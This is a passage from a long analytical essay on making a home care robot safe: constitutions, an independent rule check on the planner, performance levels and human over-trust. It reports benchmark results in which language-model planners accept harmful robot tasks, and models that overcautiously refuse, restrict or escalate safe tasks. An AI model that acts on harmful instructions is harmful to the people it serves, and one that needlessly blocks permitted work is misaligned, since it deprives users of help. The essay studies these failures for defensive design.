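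The merging step comes from *SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion paper by Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) that generated rules from 824 works of science fiction and writing about AI. A language model takes one candidate rule at a time and rejects it if it has ethical problems. It then compares the candidate with each rule already on the list, and if two overlap, it keeps the more important one. Finally, it sorts the list by importance. To build a list of 128 rules, the model rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6 percent. Because it compares rules only in pairs, it can miss a conflict among three.

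**Amending by counterexample.** The model describes a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, then rewrites the rule to cover it. It repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples, or for a set number of rounds. After ten rounds the rules tend to be general and wordy.

People are supposed to review the result before anyone uses it, and they would have a lot to correct. One generated rule reads "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which might suit a clinic but would stop a home robot from opening doors on its own. Another, based on the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", allows violence against humans in "immediate self-defense". The group that drafted the EPSRC principles had considered a right to build self-defence into robots and deleted it.

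### How well the constitutions worked

The published results date from March 2025 and use Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old. Each test question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model has to judge whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgement. To imitate a model that somebody has tampered with, the researchers also ran a second version in which they told the model that its sense of good and bad was inverted, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly.

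| Rules | Length in characters | Normal test | Inverted test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 science-fiction rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

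In the normal test, the constitutions made little difference. With the Three Laws, the model scored 1.5 points higher than it did alone. That is about 17 of the 1,140 human-labelled answers if all counted equally, and the difference could be chance. The model alone also had to answer a vaguer question, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. The best constitution gained about four points, but it scored highest of the 339 that the researchers compared on the same questions, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

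The effect is much larger in the inverted test. Without a constitution, the model mostly followed instructions and gave bad answers, but with a long one its answers still matched people's about four times in five.

Amending helped some constitutions a great deal. Five rounds raised a list of 32 picture-based rules from 68.7 to 80.6 percent on average. But the same number of rounds lowered the Three Laws' score, which was 69.7 percent after one round, 71.9 after two, 68.3 after five and 67.7 after ten. Most of the loss was in the inverted test, probably because each amendment added an exception such as "minimise harm", which requires the model to judge what counts as harm, the judgement the researchers had inverted.

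### Short or long

Short rule sets rely on the model's judgment. "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent in the normal test, higher than the Three Laws, though it gives the model almost no guidance. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, scored 88.8 percent normally and 61.3 percent when inverted. A specific rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" is more robust, because a model can tell whether a robot has left the area without knowing right from wrong.

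But specific rules have to be numerous, and long lists have drawbacks. The best constitution runs to roughly 50,000 words, more than three hours' reading, so no family or safety inspector will check it properly. The model also has to process all of it for every decision, which slows the robot down. The 32 science-fiction rules scored only two points lower with a text 24 times shorter. Length alone doesn't explain the scores, since 128 unamended picture-based rules of almost the same length averaged only 74.5 percent.

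The results on the questions from injury reports may be the most relevant to a home robot. On those questions, a list of six picture-based rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7 to 94.7 percent, while the Three Laws lowered it to 87.6 percent. These are small differences on 163 labelled answers, but they suggest that a short list can work if its rules suit the setting.

Any list of rules can still lead to wrong judgments. Sermanet and colleagues used a model to judge instructions against a constitution while it viewed a user's camera feed during a video call. It correctly allowed the user to cut a banana with a knife and objected when a hand was on the chopping board instead. On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing.

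Applying the rule to the banana is a mistake, because people who want fragile things protected are thinking of things like vases. Stating the rule's purpose or naming the objects it covers would fix this. The egg is harder, because some people do object to eating eggs, and Sermanet and colleagues treat it as a moral question for each group of users to settle. In a private home, the woman can decide.

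### Ten rules for the example robot

The following rules are in order of rank, so that a higher rule wins any conflict.

1. Stop moving at once when anyone tells you to or presses the stop button.
2. Never push, hold, lift or block a person.
3. Stay still while a child is in the room.
4. Never pick up medicines, blades or anything hot. Say where they are.
5. If you find someone on the floor, hurt or calling for help, ask whether they want help. If they say yes, or don't answer within 30 seconds, phone the number the family has chosen.
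6. Never say or imply anything false, even if asked to.
7. Don't tell anyone what happens in the house unless the woman has agreed to it or rule 5 requires it.
8. Accept a refusal. Give each reminder once and don't argue.
9. Do only your three jobs, and only for the woman and her daughter. If they disagree, the woman decides.
10. Finish one task before starting another. If you can't finish, put everything down safely, say so and wait.

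The first four rules rarely conflict, because a robot that stands still usually obeys all of them. The exception is a robot that stops in a doorway and blocks it. The woman could then roll the robot aside using the same brake release that frees a trapped person. Putting rule 1 first makes sense only because this robot stays upright without power.

Rule 5 replaces Asimov's inaction clause with a duty with a clear trigger and a clear end. It doesn't require the robot to detect falls, because the robot may be in another room and a pendant alarm would do that job better. Rule 10 addresses the kind of indecision shown by Asimov's Speedy and Winfield's robot. Most of the rules are specific enough for a tester to check, and the list fits on one page that the woman can read. A company might add a rule against encouraging her to become attached to the robot.

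Nobody has tested this list, and writing it doesn't make the robot obey it. Checking each action against the rules while the robot is running is a separate engineering problem, which Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tackle for laboratory robots in *LabGuard*.

### She refuses her pills

The dispenser's alarm goes off, the robot repeats it, and the woman says she isn't taking her pills today. Under the First Law, the robot would have to keep pressing her, since a missed dose might harm her. Under rule 8 it stops, and under rule 7 it doesn't tell her daughter.

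This respects the right to refuse treatment that Boden and colleagues mention, but it could be dangerous. Missing one dose of a heart drug may not matter much, but going a week without it might put her in hospital. It would be better for the woman, her daughter and her doctor to agree on what should happen before the robot arrives. They could decide, for example, that the dispenser itself alerts the daughter after two missed doses. If the woman becomes too confused to understand what she is refusing, the people around her will have to change the arrangement. The robot can't make that judgement, and its job excludes noticing whether she is ill.

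### She asks it to hide a fall

The robot finds a woman on the hall floor and asks whether she wants help. She says no, gets up by holding the banister, and tells it not to mention this to her daughter. Rule 7 already requires it to keep this private, so it can agree.

The difficulty comes at the weekend, when the daughter asks the robot whether her mother has fallen. It can't say no under rule 6 or yes under rule 7, but it can answer "I don't report on your mother. Please ask her." It has to give that same answer every week. If it said "no" after a good week and declined to answer after a bad one, the daughter would soon work out what a refusal meant.

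The daughter may be paying for the robot and could reasonably be furious about this, because one fall can be a warning of worse ones. The company can let the woman choose at the start to share reports of her falls with her daughter. She can switch the sharing off later, but her daughter will be able to see that it is off, because concealing the change would break rule 6. The company also needs the woman's agreement to receive reports of any fall that involves the robot. Otherwise it won't find out if people are tripping over the robot.

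### The child asks for a knife

Suppose the four-year-old says, "Porter, get me the big knife." Asimov's robot would have to obey unless it predicted an injury, which it might not do if she said the knife was for a cake. The example robot has three separate reasons not to fetch it: it stays still while she is in the room, it never picks up blades, and she isn't one of the people who can give it tasks.

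The overlap is useful because the robot will sometimes misidentify people. If she calls from the next room and it mistakes her voice for her mother's, rules 3 and 9 both fail, but rule 4 still works. The drawback is that the robot won't bring the woman a bread knife either. A catch on the knife drawer that the robot's gripper can't open would be safer still. Winfield's example of this kind of built-in ethics is the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal, whose safety doesn't depend on any reasoning.

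A harder case is a child who already has the knife. Under the ten rules the robot would do nothing, which few parents would accept. The DeepMind method is meant to find counterexamples like this one, and the company can amend rule 5 by hand, adding: "If a child is holding a blade, medicine or matches, say so loudly." The robot still shouldn't move, because a 60 kg machine reaching for a knife in a child's hand could make things worse. The rule names only three kinds of object so that the robot has no general duty to watch for danger. Even so, the family might start to rely on the robot to spot danger, and it will miss things.

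After a change like this, the company should test the rules on all the earlier conflicts again, because an added exception can break a rule that used to work. In the results Sermanet and colleagues reported, the amended Three Laws scored lower on average than the original at every stage of amendment.

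## Making the robot keep the rules

The robot's planner can't be trusted to check every movement against the ten rules alone, because it is the part most likely to misjudge a situation. Designers therefore put several layers of protection between a request and a movement. Safety engineers compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each one has holes but harm gets through only where the holes line up.

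### "Bring me the hot soup"

The 82-year-old woman is in her armchair and asks the robot to bring her a bowl of soup from the kitchen worktop. The soup is just out of the microwave. Rule 4 forbids the robot to pick up anything hot, and rule 9 limits it to its three jobs, so it should tell her where the soup is and leave it there.

The planner should get this right by itself, since the word "hot" is in the request. Its general knowledge also covers dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. But if she just says "bring me my lunch", the planner has to infer the temperature from a camera image, and soup can scald after it has stopped steaming. People can also manipulate planners into harmful actions, as Nakao and Takemoto (2026) note in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. The check on a planner's decisions therefore has to be independent of the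 planner.

The rule check is a separate test of each proposed action before the robot moves. It receives the action ("grip the bowl on the worktop"), the camera image and the ten rules, and it allows the action or blocks it. This catches a planner that has failed to apply a rule or accepted a bad request. How much the check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose each wrongly approves the action in 5 percent of risky situations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail in 0.25 percent of those situations. If the check is a second copy of the same model looking at the same picture, the two will mostly fail together and the rate stays close to 5 percent.

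So the check should use a different model or, better, a different kind of evidence. An infrared thermometer in the gripper could block any grip on an object above, say, 45 °C. It wouldn't detect hot soup in an insulated mug, and it would make the robot wait before picking up laundry straight from the tumble dryer, though that delay is harmless.

The check also has to test every step, because a task can end well even if something dangerous happened along the way. *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on simulated household tasks in which the position of one object made moving another risky. An example in this house would be lifting a laundry basket with the woman's tea standing on it. Depending on the model, they completed 52 to 73 percent of the tasks, but completed only 16 to 40 percent safely. Adding safety tips to the instructions helped some models, but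 others then finished fewer tasks.

If the planner and the check both fail, the controller still limits speed and force. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a text filter doesn't verify whether an action is within the limits of the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings. The controller would stop the robot from lifting an overloaded basket or reaching so far that it tips over. But it would let the robot carry the soup, because the bowl is light and the route is clear.

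Below the controller are the safety functions, such as a speed limit or a safe stop. Engineers build them to a stated failure rate and keep them independent of the planner. If a software fault made the robot set off at 1 m/s, the speed limit would hold it to 0.4 m/s near the woman, or 0.15 m/s when she can't step back. These functions have no information about what the robot is carrying.

If the robot is carrying hot soup, a sudden stop could itself cause an accident. Stopping from 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second means decelerating at 4 m/s², which tilts the surface of the soup by about 22 degrees. In a bowl 16 cm wide, the soup would rise about 3 cm at the front edge and probably spill towards whoever made the robot stop. This is a good reason to keep hot liquids out of the robot's job altogether.

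Finally, a person can step in. The woman can press the stop button, which works even when all the software has misjudged the situation. Telling the robot to stop is less dependable, because the robot has to hear and understand her. Her daughter or a company operator could also control the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. But the robot can travel up to 40 cm in the second it takes the woman to react, and she can't react at all to something happening out of her sight in the kitchen. A remote operator sees the problem only if somebody, or the robot itself, calls for help.

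### What language models agree to

The more often the planner is wrong, the more the lower layers have to catch. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, reports an early test of four chatbots available in December 2023. Each chatbot rated a list of robot tasks, 31 of them harmful, as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT accepted eight, Google's Gemini accepted three and Microsoft's Copilot accepted one.

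All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. This matters because one of the robot's jobs is picking things up off the floor. It might mistake a walking stick on the carpet for clutter and put it in a corner the woman can't reach without it. None of the ten rules covers this, so the company should extend rule 2 by adding "Never move a stick, frame or wheelchair unless its user asks you to."

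The wording of a task also affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. A rule check based only on the planner's summary of an action could similarly approve a harmful action if the summary were bland enough, so it should also use the scene and the movement.

The same study tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for discrimination. GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy to work with. Mistral 7B chose a sad face for a robot meeting someone "old" or "elderly", and a disgusted face for one meeting Christians, Muslims or Jews. The example robot has no sad or disgusted face, but it could still treat a visiting carer differently because of her nationality. The simplest precaution is to leave such details out of the planner's input, although a camera image would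 still reveal some of them.

These models are old, and the main safety test ran each question only once, with the chatbots filling in a table and no robot involved. By Azeem and colleagues' strict standard, a system that accepts one harmful task is unsafe until somebody finds and fixes the cause. One such failure is a sensible reason to reject a robot, but a perfect score on 31 tasks would be weak evidence of safety, since it would rule out only failure rates above about one in ten. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that language models should not be the only systems controlling a robot.

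Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 language models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, as the planner of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, and another AI model judged whether each response violated medical ethics. On average, 54.4 percent of responses did. Average violation rates ranged from 13.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude models to 80.7 percent for Meta's Llama models, and later releases were generally safer. The models tended to comply more often with harmful instructions that sounded reasonable, such as adjusting a medical device, than with openly destructive ones.

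Reminding a model to behave responsibly can't replace a rule check. The researchers added such a reminder to the instructions of the 17 worst models, and the models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. The reminder also made one small medical model refuse 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7 percent.

### Naming a danger and acting on it

Recognising a danger is easier for these models than doing the right thing about it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured the difference with ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the DeepMind benchmark behind the robot constitutions. It has three parts:

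- 319 short texts based on American emergency-department reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.
- 287 AI-generated videos, about a third of which show a realistic injury.
- 164 images, each paired with one of the robot's own physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point to things the robot may handle.

On the texts, the largest models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury from four options more than 90 percent of the time, averaging 92.3 percent. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74 percent. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less.

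Judging when to intervene was harder still. For each video, people marked the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate was within half a second of that moment in 56 percent of the videos. At 0.4 m/s, half a second means 20 cm of movement, which is a lot when a child's hand is near the gripper.

The models did worst on the robot's own limits. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of the images, depending on the model. Every image contained a forbidden object, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a planner shouldn't judge the robot's limits from images alone. A sensor in the wrist can weigh the laundry basket as soon as the robot lifts it, and the controller can put it down again if it is too heavy.

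A robot needs to decide quickly, and the smaller, faster models mostly scored lower, though they improved when they had more time to reason. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on just 200 examples, teaching it to list every object and test each one against the limit. It then broke the limits less often than any of the larger models, and its reasoning was half as long.

### Six ways to respond

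A choice between allowing and blocking an action is too crude for a home, where most problems call for a response in between. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes six responses.

| Response | When it is right | Example in this house |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Take the towels to the bathroom |
| Refuse | The goal is harmful | Hide the woman's walking stick |
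| Clarify | Something is missing from the request | "Put that away", with two things on the floor |
| Constrain | The task is fine with precautions | Move the basket, after someone takes the tea off it |
| Recover | Something went wrong, but the robot can fix it | Pick up a towel that slipped from the gripper |
| Escalate | Something went wrong and a person is needed | Call for help when the washing machine leaks |

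The benchmark has 1,092 single scenes, which use the first four responses, and 540 sequences of two to eight images, which use all six. To be fully right, a model must pick the correct response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. Three experts labelled a sample without seeing the official answers. Their majority label matched the official answer in 94.0 percent of the sampled scenes and 91.7 percent of the sampled sequences, so the right response is fairly clear to people.

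Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 existing models. It was fully right on 56.1 percent of the single scenes and 61.5 percent of the sequences. It picked the correct response about 72 percent of the time in both, so in some of its failures it chose the right response but made a mistake afterward. When it correctly identified the danger in sequences that called for precautions, its plan for dealing with the danger still failed 20.2 percent of the time. The images are AI-generated, and a real kitchen might be easier or harder.

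Most of its errors were overcautious. It never went ahead with a harmful goal, and it went ahead in only 4.6 percent of the scenes where it should have refused, asked or taken precautions. But it restricted 49.2 percent of the safe single scenes and 42.1 percent of the safe sequences, by refusing, asking a needless question or adding a needless precaution.

### Why too much caution is a harm

A score that counts only dangerous errors rewards a useless robot. A model that answered "constrain" to everything would make no such errors, but it would also never simply do as it was asked. Only about a quarter of the benchmark's single scenes are safe as they stand, while nearly all requests in a home are. If the woman makes ten harmless requests a day and the robot restricts half of them, she gets five pointless questions, precautions or refusals.

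The woman may then say yes to every question without listening, even when the question matters. Her daughter may look for a way to switch the check off. When the robot won't do something, the woman will probably do it herself, though her hands are less steady than the robot's.

This applies to the soup as well. If the robot follows rule 4, an unsteady woman of 82 has to carry a hot bowl from the kitchen to her armchair, and she may not be safer than if the robot carried it slowly. The rule still seems right, because a robot that spilled soup into her lap would have created a danger she didn't choose, and nobody has measured how often it would spill. But the company should treat the refusal as a drawback and look for a way to avoid the problem. A chair and a small table beside the worktop would let her eat without carrying the bowl across the room.

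### Calling for help too early

Training can make over-caution worse. Cui and colleagues trained two models small enough to run on a robot on about 40,000 examples of safe responses. The table shows how the larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, did on the sequences before and after training, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Percentage of relevant sequences | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.5-4B | After safety training |
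|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 61.5 | 13.1 | 27.4 |
| Went ahead when it shouldn't have | 3.4 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| Restricted a safe task | 42.1 | 47.4 | 71.9 |
| Tried to fix what needed a person | 5.7 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Called a person for what it could fix | 22.2 | 7.1 | 55.6 |

The training removed the dangerous errors in the sequences and doubled the overall score, but it also led the model to hand over control in more than half the cases where it could have solved the problem itself. This is probably because calling for help is easy to learn, while telling a fixable failure from a hopeless one requires understanding what went wrong. That explanation is a guess, which the benchmark results neither confirm nor rule out.

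Suppose the robot has three small mishaps a day that it could fix, such as a dropped towel. The untrained model would call the daughter needlessly about once or twice a week, and the trained one about 12 times. A daughter who gets 12 calls a week about towels will stop answering, and then she will miss the call about the leaking washing machine. The untrained model is no better, since it would try to deal with about half of the real emergencies by itself.

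A company should therefore measure the two errors separately instead of combining them into one score. It can also handle the easy cases with a fixed procedure instead of the model. For example, if the robot drops something soft and nobody is near, it tries once more, and if that fails, it leaves the object and tells the woman.

### Failures per hour

Engineers measure safety functions differently, using the five performance levels in the standard ISO 13849-1. According to the standard's definition, quoted by the safety switch maker IDEC, a level describes how well the safety-related parts of a control system perform their function under foreseeable conditions. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the protection unable to work. The table shows the upper limit of each range, taken from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level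 (PL)*.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | At most one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years of running |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

A designer finds the required level using a chart that Certifico reproduces, based on how severe the injury could be, how often someone is exposed, and whether the person can avoid it. The speed limit on the example robot needs level d. Being knocked over could break the woman's hip, which is a serious injury, and she could hardly get out of the robot's way, but she is seldom near it because it works while she is seated or elsewhere. If it worked around her all day, the speed limit would need level e, so a narrow job also makes the engineering easier.

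The figures of 61.5 percent and one in a million measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the AI model is hundreds of thousands of times too unreliable. A benchmark score is a share of test questions, most of them deliberately difficult, and a needless question or a muddled explanation counts as an error. A performance level is a rate over time and includes only failures that remove the protection.

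For a rough conversion, suppose the robot runs for 100 hours a month and meets one scene a month where it should hold back. With Claude Opus 5.5's 4.6 percent error rate, it would wrongly go ahead about once in 22 months, or once in 2,200 hours. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the model fails at about 460 times the allowed rate. Across 10,000 homes, the model would make about 5,500 wrong decisions a year, while a level d speed limit would fail at most 12 times. Many of the wrong decisions would hurt nobody, but a failed speed limit would also be harmless if the robot was moving slowly.

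The causes of failure also differ, which matters more than the arithmetic. The calculation behind a performance level is based largely on the rates at which parts wear out or break at random, which engineers know from long experience. An AI model doesn't wear out, but if it mistakes a bowl that has stopped steaming for a cool one, it will tend to make that mistake in every house on the same day. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier criticism of applying methods meant for random hardware failures to AI. Testing can't easily solve the problem, because showing that a model fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, and each new version would have to be tested from the start.

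Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Better models will help, but improving accuracy alone would be a slow way to meet those standards. A planner that was right 99.9 percent of the time and faced one risky decision an hour would still fail a thousand times more often than performance level d allows.

A performance level rates how reliably a function works, not whether it is the right function. A speed limit at level e, for example, would still let the robot carry scalding soup to the armchair at a permitted 0.15 m/s.

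The designer should sort the possible harms by which layer can prevent them. Safety functions with a calculated failure rate should handle those that simple hardware can prevent, such as hitting the woman too fast. Regulation is moving this way too. The 2025 standard for industrial robots states its requirements for such functions explicitly instead of implying them, according to OEM Magazine, and ISO's coming standard for service robots adds information about them. The robot's job should exclude tasks where only good judgement can prevent serious harm, such as handing over pills or hot soup.

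That leaves the planner and the rule check with mistakes that are mostly annoying, such as putting towels in the wrong cupboard, so the company can make both systems less cautious. The robot should go ahead with a task if the worst outcome is a badly folded towel.

Rule 3, which requires the robot to stay still while a child is in the room, shows how the sorting works. Recognising a child takes a camera and an AI model, and no one can state an hourly failure rate for that. Detecting that something is close takes only the distance sensors in the robot's base. The safety function should therefore stop the robot when anything comes too close to its path, and the planner should also apply the stricter rule about children. The robot will stop for a cat or a moved chair too. Sensors at ankle height will miss a child leaning over the arm of the sofa, so the robot still needs its soft covers and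 low speed.

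## Over-trust in the robot

The woman herself is the last layer of protection, but she is effective only while she pays attention. Over-trust, meaning too much reliance on the robot, removes that layer even if every part of the robot works as designed. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot as much as its reliability at each task warrants. For example, she could sensibly leave the robot alone with the towels and still check whatever it tells her about her pills.

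### When a check is worth the trouble

Suppose the robot's pill reminders are right 98 percent of the time. The rest of the time it mistakes another beep, such as the microwave's, for the dispenser's alarm, and she takes an extra dose from the bottle in the cupboard. Checking means looking at the dispenser first, which costs her 1 unit of effort. A wrong dose costs 500 units. If she doesn't check, the average cost of each reminder is

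$$0.02 \times 500 = 10$$

The burden of checking is a tenth of that, so she should check every time. More generally, a check is worthwhile if its burden is less than the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm the mistake would do. With these numbers, she could stop checking only if the robot were right more than 99.8 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, skipping the check would do half a unit of harm on average, and her trust would be well calibrated.

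The figure of 500 is a guess, but skipping the check would make sense only if a wrong dose did less than 50 units of harm. Even a check that caught only half the mistakes would save 5 units and use 1.

She will learn the opposite from her own experience. With one reminder a day, she has a 55 percent chance of a month without a mistake and a 16 percent chance of three such months in a row. To be confident that the robot is right more than 99.8 percent of the time, she would need about 1,500 correct reminders in a row, which would take over four years. Few people would keep checking for that long. Once she stops, she will miss most of the mistakes, so her trust can keep growing even if the robot gets worse.

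*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) reproduced this pattern in an experiment where 110 people imagined a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an exciting trip out of phone contact and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the cat and call for help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant chose the exciting trips on those days. Participants checked less and less as the successful days added up. A demonstration of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little lasting effect.

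People probably take more risks with an imaginary cat than with a real one. But 21 successful feedings rule out only failure rates above about one in seven, so anyone who stopped checking after three weeks had little reason to stop.

### Following a robot that had just got lost

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a well-known Georgia Tech experiment in which seeing a robot make a mistake did not correct people's over-trust in it. A hidden researcher steered a brightly coloured robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For half the volunteers it went straight there, and for the others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

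The volunteers, who didn't know that an emergency was planned, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the door they had used to enter the building.

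*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it make a mistake. Most of those 13 said afterwards that they had noticed the mistake.

The researchers then tested what would discourage people from following the robot, using 16 more volunteers. For several of them the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner reports that five people met an immobilised robot and six received wrong directions during the emergency itself. The robot pointed those six to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in.

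Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. In a later account, the researchers give the number who followed or waited as 40 instead of 39. The follow-up groups were too small to compare with one another, but only the robot's mistakes during the emergency seemed to make anyone hesitate.

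### Whether they trusted the robot or the experimenters

The volunteers knew they were in a university study, so they may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) concede much of this in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*. Several volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised that they had a choice. Although 81 percent said that following the robot meant they trusted it, they may have inferred this from having just followed it. The volunteers also gave the scene low ratings for realism. *Using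 Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's laboratory, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

Computer simulations gave the opposite result. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) found that about half of the participants in a timed maze reported less trust after a robot guided them badly. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner ran a simulated office evacuation with 480 people. When the robot led the way to an exit, 75 percent followed it if it had made no mistakes and 60 percent if it had. When a crowd ran the other way, the figures were 45 and 12 percent.

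People trust a robot less after it makes mistakes, at least when they are at a computer. In a physical evacuation, smoke may stop them from thinking it over, or the presence of experimenters may reassure them. The Georgia Tech data can't separate these explanations. A follow-up, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), surprised 112 people with a smoke alarm, and about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. They had also signed up for a study, so the presence of experimenters may have reassured them too.

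Wagner and colleagues describe better evidence, an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which the students didn't know they were taking part. A robot outside a locked dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. When it posed as a food delivery robot, people who were alone let it in about 80 percent of the time. Fifteen participants thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Opening a door is a smaller step than following a robot through smoke, and some of the 15 may not have taken the idea seriously. Still, no experimenter was there to reassure them, so trust in experimenters can't be the whole explanation.

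It is less clear how far this applies to a home. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies are tense and react to a robot without considering how well it performs, whereas people at home are usually relaxed and attentive. The woman may well judge the robot more critically at breakfast than the volunteers did in the smoke. But she could face an emergency at home too. When her kitchen smoke alarm sounds, the robot should stop against a wall, clear of the door, and say "I can't guide you. Please leave," because she might follow it if it kept moving.

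### The robot's word against her memory

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the woman's situation. In this study, 176 people watched an online video of a family healthcare robot, a talking head called Furhat. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m. Participants took the user's place and decided what to do.

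Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68 percent chose the robot's. It made no significant difference whether the robot was chatty or curt, or whether it explained itself. In the version with more explanation, the robot gave details from its records, including a change to the schedule made from an iPad on the family's shared account. In the other, it only stated the time.

The explanation did change whom people blamed. Half of those who heard little explanation thought the user had made the mistake, compared with 22 percent of those who heard more. The second group more often suspected that somebody else in the household had changed the settings. What people suspected was also linked to what they did:

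| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| A fault in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else changed the settings | 35 | 34% |

Nearly half of the people who blamed the robot still followed its instructions, which Wang and colleagues see as a sign of over-trust. They suggest that following a machine takes less effort than questioning it.

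The evidence of over-trust is weaker than it seems, because nobody told the participants how reliable the robot was. An electronic schedule is often more accurate than a person's memory, so trusting it can be sensible. The participants also couldn't rely on their own memory, only on that of a stranger in a video. And the listed answers didn't include checking the label or ringing a pharmacist, as a careful person would.

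The study was also too small to show that explanations are useless. Among people who chose one of the two times, 73 percent followed the robot that explained little and 63 percent followed the one that explained more. A study with about 83 people in each group could easily miss a real difference of that size.

The finding supports the decision to have the example robot only repeat the dispenser's alarm. The robot has no schedule of its own that a grandchild could change with a tablet, or that it could use to dispute the woman's memory. If she says she has already taken the pill, it should tell her to look at the dispenser, where an empty compartment would confirm it.

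### Attentive and wrong

A friendly manner can lead people to trust a robot more than its performance justifies. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area for marked cubes with a robot dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog was either good or bad at finding the right cubes. It also either ignored the students or followed them around, doing a "happy dance" when they succeeded and hanging its head when they didn't.

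The students then solved nine picture puzzles, and the dog recommended an answer to each one. Five of its answers were wrong. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Students whose incompetent dog had been inattentive copied it less. This difference was only marginally significant, but the questionnaires showed the same pattern much more clearly. In interviews, 68 percent of the students with the attentive, incompetent dog said they trusted it highly, compared with 30 percent of those whose incompetent dog ignored them. Some said the dog made mistakes just as they did.

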